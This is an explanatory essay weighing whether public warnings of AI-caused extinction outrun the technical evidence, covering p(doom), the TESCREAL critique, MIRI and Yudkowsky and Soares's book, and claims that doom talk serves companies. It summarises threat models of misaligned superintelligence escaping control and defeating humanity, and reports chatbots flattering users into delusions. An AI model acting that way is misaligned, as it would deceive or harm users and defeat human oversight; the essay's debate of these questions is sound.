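# Do stories of AI doom add fear beyond the technical evidence?

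## What the dispute is about

Since 2023, well-known researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some critics say the warnings reflect the assumptions of a philosophical movement or the interests of an industry, and make public and policy discussion more fearful than the technical evidence warrants. Others see the concern as a reasonable response to real uncertainty about systems that nobody knows how to control reliably.

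Both sides are arguing about doom narratives, public accounts in which advanced AI leads, by default or with substantial probability, to human extinction or loss of control. The term is neutral, and a doom narrative may turn out to be true. Technical evidence, by contrast, means the test results, incidents, capability measurements and formal arguments that bear on how AI systems behave.

### Three claims and two baselines

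The critics make three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. The origin claim is that the doom narrative comes from a movement's assumptions. Its best-known version is the argument about "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven ideologies that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say drive the race to build general AI. The excess claim is that the narrative produces more fear than the evidence warrants. The effect claim is that this fear changes public opinion or government policy.

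The origin claim does not establish the excess claim, because a movement with peculiar beliefs can still be the first to notice a real danger. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue more generally that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together", and that a research community with objectionable origins may develop in a valuable direction, or the reverse. Origin still matters somewhat. If people would have believed in AI doom whatever the test results, an outsider can learn very little from their confidence and has to go through their arguments one by one. The effect claim is independent of both. A large and unjustified fear may change nothing if voters care more about prices and jobs, while a few worried officials can change a good deal without the public noticing.

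People often accept or reject the claims together. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps, an "ethics" camp concerned with harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and an "alignment" camp focused on AI that escapes control. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.) Bristow and colleagues write that the root difference is arguably how likely each camp thinks uncontrollable AI is. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Their critics think this is impossible or give it a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. People who accept the critics' estimate need another explanation for why so many intelligent people are afraid, and they can find one in the history of a movement.

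Whether fear goes "beyond the evidence" depends on the baseline. The baseline could be the fear that a well-informed person ought to have, or the fear that the public would have had if it had never heard the doom narrative.

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam and tells the town below. Nobody there had worried about the dam, and now most people do. The engineer has added a great deal of fear, but people may be only as afraid as the crack warrants, or still not afraid enough. A true warning can therefore raise fear without making it excessive. Conversely, if a disaster film had already made the town too afraid of a sound dam, a later false alarm might add no fear.

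The two baselines require different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can estimate how much fear a doom message adds by showing it to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. Such an experiment can't show that the added fear is excessive, because that depends on how dangerous AI is and how much fear that danger deserves. Two people who agree that the chance of extinction is 2 percent may still disagree about how much to fear it.

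### The movements behind the early warnings

The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason well under uncertainty, often with probability theory, and they took up AI extinction risk early. In 2000, Yudkowsky had founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear what such systems might do, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks. Effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011, uses evidence and argument to find where effort does the most good. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill shaped it. Many of its adherents give to global health or animal welfare, but the movement also became a large funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the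 movement, granted MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Around 2017, Ord and MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. They are therefore especially concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 essay. Longtermists consider extinction worse because it would prevent all future lives as well as end all present ones, but this doesn't make it more likely. People who care nothing for distant generations also have reason to object to being killed. Anyone who claims that fear of AI doom comes from longtermism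 therefore has to explain the high probability estimates as well as the high stakes.

### P(doom)

Members of these circles often summarize their view as p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The expression seems to go back to a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong, the community's own forum, in May 2009. Tyler, a skeptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that they might start out wanting to save the world and then proclaim its end, adding that "Doom sells." The first known use of the term therefore included an early version of the origin and excess claims, made by a participant in the forum.

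A p(doom) figure is hard to interpret because speakers use it for different outcomes and time spans. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of its possible meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks). Another version assumes superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The question that matters most may differ between versions. It may be whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether aligning a superintelligence is hard.

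A reader replying to King gave the example of two people who both expect AI to take power away from humanity without killing everyone. One counts that as doom and puts the chance of doom at 90 percent. The other counts only extinction as doom, puts the chance at 5 percent, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Although their figures are far apart, they expect the same outcome and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

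The same person can give very different figures for AI risk, depending on what the figure covers and whether it takes account of other people's views. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a chance of around 50 percent that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Newspapers reported the 50 percent figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent after considering what other people thought.

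Yudkowsky himself dislikes p(doom). A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces a thread in which he complains that the number leaves out what people might do to change the outcome, that two people with the same figure may have very different models of the world, and that most of those asked have no training in making such estimates. He says people use it socially like a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. He has still given very high figures himself, and told the journalist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill Roose.

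A more basic objection concerns whether any such number can be right or wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, a calculation anyone could repeat. Human extinction has no comparable set of past cases, and the estimate changes with how an AI catastrophe is classified. It could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a species dying out, or something with no precedent. Good forecasters earn their track records on events such as elections and ceasefires, where results come soon and they can learn from their mistakes. The essay recommends making claims that tests can refute, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behavior, rather than dismissing AI risk.

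The argument is strong against treating a p(doom) of 15 percent as a measurement. It also weakens the claim that the public is too frightened, because that claim relies on an estimate of how frightened the public should be, and that estimate also lacks a set of past cases. People can still ask whether particular warnings match particular test results. Governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one, and people can similarly ask whether the precautions demanded for AI would make sense across a range of plausible risks.

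P(doom) came into general use despite these objections. By September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew mass attention to the subject, Axios was describing it as a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

### How the warnings reached the public

For its first decade, the doom narrative had a small audience. Yudkowsky wrote about AI risk in online essays and in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic volume that Bostrom co-edited. In 2011 his institute, later renamed MIRI, worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much wider readership. It argued at length that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Donations to MIRI and similar organizations rose in 2014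 and 2015. More books for general readers followed, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017 and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019.

People easily confuse two public appeals about AI from 2023. In March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also an angry response from researchers who, in Bristow and colleagues' summary, thought it gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks and disregarded the harm the AI industry was already doing. The same year, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and other signatories said that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should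 with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

The pause letter called for a specific act, while the one-sentence statement asked only that the risk be ranked as a priority, without giving a probability or date. A scientist who put the probability of doom at 1 percent could sign it. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but poor evidence that they expected doom. This distinction mattered once governments took up the subject, as Britain did at its Bletchley Park summit that November.

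MIRI grew more pessimistic. On April Fools' Day 2022, but in apparent earnest, Yudkowsky announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment. In January 2024 the institute said that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim is that if anyone, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim is not about any existing system, and the book gives no firm date.

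*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their argument, which starts from how developers make these systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing a language model's behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wanted things, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted to keep its queen. Developers cannot reliably choose what it ends up wanting. Evolution favored survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream, and training for helpfulness might likewise produce goals that look strange in new conditions. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and, they argue, would defeat them as surely as a modern army would defeat cavalry from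 1825. They conclude that governments should agree to halt all work that could lead to superintelligence.

Kraus finds the case vivid but unproven. It depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would manage to overthrow humanity, and what people do before anyone builds one. He points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the result and change course. He also thinks it is far too early for skeptics to say they have won the argument, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

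Yudkowsky and Soares mean to alarm people. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on their book's website, Soares rejects the advice to talk to politicians about job losses or bioterrorism instead. He considers that dishonest and, judging by his own conversations with elected officials, unnecessary. He adds that measures against deepfakes will not stop a superintelligence. "If the alarm is not sounded now, then when?" he asks. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics agree that the narrative is supposed to affect policy, but disagree about whether the alarm is proportionate to the danger.

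People within the movements also disagree. The guide *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, lists a review by MacAskill among critiques of the book. MacAskill has put his p(doom) at between 1 and 10 percent, while Yudkowsky's is above 95 percent.

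## The argument that doom is a movement's worldview

Yudkowsky and MacAskill disagree widely about the probability of doom, but some critics think they agree on something more basic. Gebru and Torres associate both men with one group of ideologies, along with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who calls developing AI a moral obligation and considers doom very unlikely. On this view, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to cure every disease share a picture of the future that few outsiders hold, and they rely on it when they should rely on evidence.

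### Seven ideologies and one family tree

Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres had made much of the case the year before in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig. Gebru and Torres wanted to know why companies are trying to build AGI, so they treat the fear of AGI as a by-product of the wish to build it. According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on writings by leading figures in the AGI effort, journalists' investigations of projects and financial ties, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism.

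The last four letters of TESCREAL stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the movements behind the early warnings. The other four ideologies are less familiar. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn people into "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater mental powers. The Extropians, a libertarian group whose institute opened in 1988, were the first organized transhumanists. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to advance technology beyond what people can understand. Modern cosmists, chiefly the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want humanity's descendants to spread through the universe and re-engineer it.

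The lineage begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres distinguish this older eugenics from a second wave that began around the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. They count the TESCREAL ideologies as part of that second wave. They also argue that old attitudes survived in it, citing a preoccupation with IQ and a racist claim about intelligence that Bostrom made in an email to the Extropian mailing list. Bostrom later apologized for using a racial slur in the email but, Torres writes, did not retract the claim itself.

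The same people and donors do turn up repeatedly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote some of longtermism's founding papers, while Yudkowsky started LessWrong. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel also invested early in the AI company DeepMind, as did Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organizations devoted to existential risk. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, provided $500 million through his companies of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year.

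The best-supported part of the case is that one social circle paid both for the warnings and for several of the laboratories they were about. The movement's descent from eugenics explains much less. It may account for the interest in ranking minds, but nothing in Galton's or Huxley's ideas implies that a machine will kill everyone. It also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's estimate is so much higher than MacAskill's.

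### Utopia and extinction as one belief

Gebru and Torres call the AGI paradise and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". A machine that could end disease and death would also be powerful enough to destroy the people who built it. Torres writes that longtermists pioneered AI safety to ensure that AGI becomes a "God" rather than a "demon", and that doomers and accelerationists, for all their quarrels, share the belief that AGI could be either.

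Yudkowsky fits the description better than his reputation suggests. He still thinks superintelligence is desirable if somebody can align it, and says there is "nothing else our species can bet on" if humans are eventually to colonize the galaxies. His warnings also attracted people to the project he was warning against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Arc reports this remark alongside Thiel's investment in DeepMind.

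Still, people can draw opposite predictions from the same premise without sharing a faith. Physicists who believed in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible could foresee both power stations and bombs. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible will probably expect it to have enormous effects, good or bad. Whether it is possible remains an open question, and the fact that believers predict both paradise and ruin doesn't help to answer it.

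The best-known reply to the TESCREAL argument is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan concedes a good deal of the argument, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

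Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. People in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train" when someone stops following an argument to its strange conclusions, and they do so at different points. One person may accept the case for AI risk but reject the idea that a larger, less happy population can be better than a smaller, happier one. Another works on preventing engineered pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to the ideologies. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race, which could be true even if only a handful of founders and funders held them.

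One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on the movement's history. An engineer tests a bridge or a drug against a defined use, but a system meant to do anything has no defined use to test against. They therefore want developers to build "well-scoped" systems for particular purposes. Globaia's guide gives the example of Galactica, a scientific language model whose online demonstration Meta withdrew after three days in 2022 because users had obtained authoritative-sounding nonsense from it. Alignment researchers, drawing on a very different history, make a similar complaint that nobody can verify what a general system will do in new conditions.

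### A worldview and its parts

Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, makes an argument that depends much less on history. In 2025 she responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book with *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She found the book alarmingly compelling while reading it, and then found the opposing case compelling when she turned to that. She compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once, and concludes that she was dealing with two worldviews.

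Samuel describes a worldview as a set of basic assumptions, evidence and methods of interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support each other. An outsider who takes in the story as a whole can easily miss a wrong assumption or a value they don't share, and will then find the story more plausible than it is. Samuel therefore advises examining the parts separately.

Her own account of the book gives enough detail to try this. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that companies "grow" AI systems without understanding what is inside them. Their evidence includes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, although nobody had trained them to do so and the companies had tried to make them less flattering. Their method is to treat such failures as a sign of what far more capable systems will do. Yudkowsky's values include settling other solar systems, but a reader can reject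 that value without weakening the argument. The method matters much more, because evidence that chatbots flatter people into delusions doesn't by itself show that a more capable system would exterminate them.

Samuel applies the same analysis to people who see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, although her title singles out the doomers. They assume that societies will have time to adapt, as they did with earlier technologies. Their view is also a way of interpreting evidence, and it also goes beyond what anyone has observed about AI.

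### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison between AI and apocalyptic belief in a 2008 article and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found unhappiness with the present world, the expectation of a radically new one, and the promise of new bodies fit to live in it. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies would be machines. Geraci was writing mainly about hope, and his comparison fits Kurzweil, who expects to transcend illness and death, much better than a warning that everyone will die.

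Later writers have extended this argument to the warnings. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot calls the prophesied AI apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and finds it more interesting as an expression of repressed anxieties than as a guide to policy. According to a Religion News Service article, some believers find talk of the end of the world reassuring because it testifies to the power of a God who is on their side. Visions of an all-powerful AI may similarly persuade some people that they should be the ones to control it.

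The resemblance is real in that a small group believes it has understood something the world has missed, and that history is approaching a turning point that will lead to either paradise or ruin. But the reassurance described by Religion News Service suits people who are building AGI, and hardly suits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want everyone to stop. In their version nobody is saved, including those who believed the warning. They also think the catastrophe, unlike the Last Judgment, can be prevented by governments. And they base their prediction on claims about how training works, which engineers can examine without sharing their hopes.

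Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), also notes that Christian millenarians expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, while modern predictions mostly have technology destroying it. He therefore looks for predecessors among secular scares. He finds that the Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear of this kind and that the first one appeared right after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Later scares were about radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming.

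Landau-Taylor describes a common life cycle for predictions of doom. Intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilization if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions that they are careful to state. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though usually no one has refuted the original argument. He thinks the unjustified step is always from "possible in principle" to "soon". He gives the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032, but many readers took the title for a prediction, and the authors had to add a clarification at the top.

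Landau-Taylor's history of earlier scares is a good reason to check how a warning changed on its way to the public, but a poorer guide to whether the next warning is false. Survivors will always find that past predictions of extinction failed, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Some dangers also shrank because people acted on them. He writes that most wealthy countries mandated pollution controls in the 1970s and that industry replaced the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer. Other items on his list are less settled than he suggests. For example, some climate scientists still defend the nuclear winter models. He accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. For AI, the claim that catastrophe will come soon depends on what the systems can do and how fast they improve, and the fate of earlier scares is not evidence about either.

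### What researchers found inside the community

If a shared worldview affects what people conclude about AI, it should show in how they work. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), also published in *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself by examining its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. A student may read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from the same network, then take a job at an AI company and read safety research on the community's forums.

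*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards for the field, describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its warnings about close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk of an intellectual monoculture. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, makes a similar point about institutions. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them escape academia's problems but may also have lost them some of its strengths.

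Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so their work cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, offer a comparison. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of the links joined researchers in the same category. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers in 73.5 percent of their collaborations, only slightly more than the 68.2 percent for ethics researchers working with each other. Many safety papers deal with technical matters such as robustness and have little to do with extinction, so the figure is weak evidence about doomers in particular. If insularity is a reason to distrust a field's conclusions, it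 applies nearly as much to AI ethics, the critics' own field.

The clearest signs of a difference in values are the topics that AI safety and AI ethics papers study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Only 11 percent of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro connect this to the TESCREAL argument that a movement claiming to protect humanity has decided whose injuries count as a catastrophe. But part of the contrast comes from their definitions. They assigned each paper to only one field, and they defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to mean problems such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A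 paper about racial bias would therefore normally be classified as ethics, whatever its authors thought about safety.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied language rather than people. They took one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. They compared how the texts describe the future, the present social order, the role of science, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three present the future as largely fixed unless readers adopt the author's remedy at a critical moment. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is organized resistance by marginalized communities.

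Three texts are a thin basis for generalizing about three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev don't claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers. "Determinism" is also an odd description of MIRI's position, since a group that campaigns to stop something evidently thinks people can stop it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's more useful finding is that the critics' own manifesto similarly describes a bad future on the way and one kind of action that can avert it. This suggests that the pattern is common in manifestos generally and is weak evidence of whether any of them is right.

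### Which assumptions the argument needs

Critics find several assumptions inside the doom narrative. It matters a great deal which of them the extinction argument could do without.

Gebru and Torres trace the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can be measured and increased without limit back to IQ testing and eugenics. But a machine could be dangerous even if no such quantity exists. It would only need to surpass people at the abilities that win a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could be mediocre at everything else. The assumption does matter for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly. That scenario requires skill at AI research to carry over into many other skills, which people may take for granted if they think of intelligence as one substance. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Eric Drexler, an engineer known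 for his early work on nanotechnology, criticizes a related assumption, the "unconditional anthropomorphism" with which safety researchers expect every sufficiently capable system to resemble an animal, although no struggle for survival shaped it. Whether capable systems would seek power is a separate technical dispute.

The fear of AI doom depends on superintelligence coming soon much more than the argument for doom does. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone "if anyone builds it" includes no date, and Yudkowsky avoids giving one. But somebody who expected superintelligence in three hundred years would have little reason to be afraid now, or to halt research this decade. Landau-Taylor thinks the doomers added the belief that it is coming soon, since writers had imagined robots overthrowing humanity at least since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920.

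The probability of doom also depends on whether there is a single decisive moment. Yudkowsky argues that humanity has to align a superintelligence on the first try, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. An estimate above 95 percent seems to need an assumption like this. If dangerous systems instead fail in small and visible ways first, developers and governments get chances to correct them, and a very high estimate becomes hard to defend. A moderate estimate can still be defended, because people could ignore the warnings or gradually hand over control until they were unable to take it back.

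Critics most often attack the assumption that future people matter more than anything else, but the argument for AI doom depends on that assumption least. Torres writes that for longtermists the worst part of an AGI apocalypse would be the trillions of people never born, followed by the eight billion deaths. That may describe some longtermists fairly, but it doesn't affect how likely the apocalypse is. A 1 percent chance of extinction within thirty years amounts to about 80 million expected deaths at today's population, without counting future people. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has offended critics by saying that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". His reasoning applies equally well if only people alive now matter.

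Longtermism makes a difference when the chance of extinction is tiny or the proposed sacrifice is huge. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be eight. Bostrom has calculated that, given even a small chance of an enormous digital population in the future, a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than a billion present lives. Such reasoning could justify nearly anything, and Torres is right to be alarmed by it. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI and replied that enough should survive to repopulate the Earth, because there would still be a chance of reaching the stars. That reply is about how much to sacrifice and gives no reason to think AGI is dangerous.

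Brennan answers that hardly anyone worries about AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The people who have rearranged their lives around the risk mostly expect advanced AI within decades, and the philosophers among them generally treat calculations like Bostrom's as paradoxes to be solved. Critics also tend to quote longtermists at their most extreme. Globaia's guide quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill as writing that "we may simply ignore" the effects of an action over the next hundred or even thousand years. *Eigenism* (2026), a philosophical work that is itself critical of longtermism, quotes them more fully as writing that "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" those effects, which is still startling but more qualified.

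### Where a belief came from and how it reads evidence

The obvious reply is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, opens by arguing that when a book claims everyone will die if technology companies succeed, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. Brennan similarly thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, since people who believe AI might cause extinction within thirty years worry more about AI, while people who don't believe this worry more about climate change.

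Torres's own views give this reply some support, because Torres rejects the whole TESCREAL bundle and still fears what technology will do. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

The worry is also older and wider than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect thinking machines to take control. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks before he began warning about them in 2023, and one of his reasons was the technical point that identical digital models can pool what they learn in a way that human brains cannot. Critics reply that such endorsements aren't entirely independent. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*,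 the movement set out to collect them from authoritative scientists, including Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hinton has also said that he adjusts his estimate of the risk for what other people think. Ten worried scientists who have read each other's statements should count for less than ten who reached the same conclusion separately. But Hinton did not reject this argument about neural networks, although he was well placed to reject a bad one.

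Where a belief came from can't show that it is false. The critics' stronger argument is that shared assumptions can determine how people interpret ambiguous evidence, and most of the evidence about future AI is ambiguous. For example, people can have the facts right about the chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and still interpret them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases show that developers can't control what training produces. An ethics researcher may see companies releasing a harmful product to vulnerable people, and someone who regards AI as normal technology may see a defect that regulation and better testing will fix.

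Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely about the risk if they started with different estimates. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if AI systems are on course to escape control as it would be otherwise. Someone who had put the chance at 50 percent should now put it at 83 percent, while someone who began at one in a thousand should move only to about one in two hundred. They can end up even further apart if they also disagree about the factor of five. A person who thinks the system was merely imitating stories from its training data may consider the result equally likely either way, and so won't change their estimate. In a community where nearly everyone starts with a high estimate and reads such results in the same way, each new test will seem to confirm what everyone already thought, and few colleagues will be around to object.

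This gives outsiders a reason to discount agreement within the movement, but no way to know by how much. It applies equally to critics who assume from the start that nobody will ever build an uncontrollable system. People on both sides could reduce the problem by saying beforehand which results would change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little help, according to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. A parable can make an argument easier to understand, but no experiment on a real system can refute a parable.

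## The argument that doom serves companies and campaigners

Gebru and Torres attribute the doom narrative to its promoters' beliefs, while other critics attribute it to the interests of those who profit from it. Writers on the left and in AI ethics mostly say that AI companies profit. Market liberals say that the news media and campaign groups do, and they expect a frightened public to demand laws that hurt AI companies and their customers.

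### Doom as a sales pitch

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarizes its two main complaints. The editors thought that such talk pushed countries to race each other in developing AI, and that this race brought companies investment, weakened calls for regulation and raised the danger of a catastrophic war fought with AI weapons. They also thought doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes this conclusion and disputes it.

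The idea that fear sells AI was already circulating in April 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* compared OpenAI with Facebook. Facebook's critics had claimed in 2019 that disinformation on social media could swing elections. Advertisers want to persuade people, so they could take that criticism as a recommendation. Similarly, someone who hears that OpenAI's software may one day overpower humanity may conclude that it can handle routine work such as invoices. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) revived the argument after a new wave of warnings that autumn. Marx thinks the greater threat is what the companies are doing to the environment.

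Philip Ball's version of the argument, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), is about who gets to define the problem. Ball argues that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so when these men announce that their invention may kill everyone, journalists assume they know best. He calls the result "narrative capture". He doesn't think the executives are simply lying, because they now seem to believe the myth.

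In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Natasha Lennard calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She does not address whether tech executives believe their warnings, but she finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

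Neither argument requires a conspiracy. Investors may have favored founders who sincerely expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. But a belief can be convenient without existing for that reason. Makers of smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar and persistent critic of the industry, rejects the marketing explanation but is unimpressed by the warnings. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that the insiders believe what they are saying, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it.

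A more specific charge is that companies use the distant danger to shape the rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center, points out that OpenAI always limits its calls for regulation to artificial general intelligence, or to models above a certain threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger that the people building AI will decide how governments control it.

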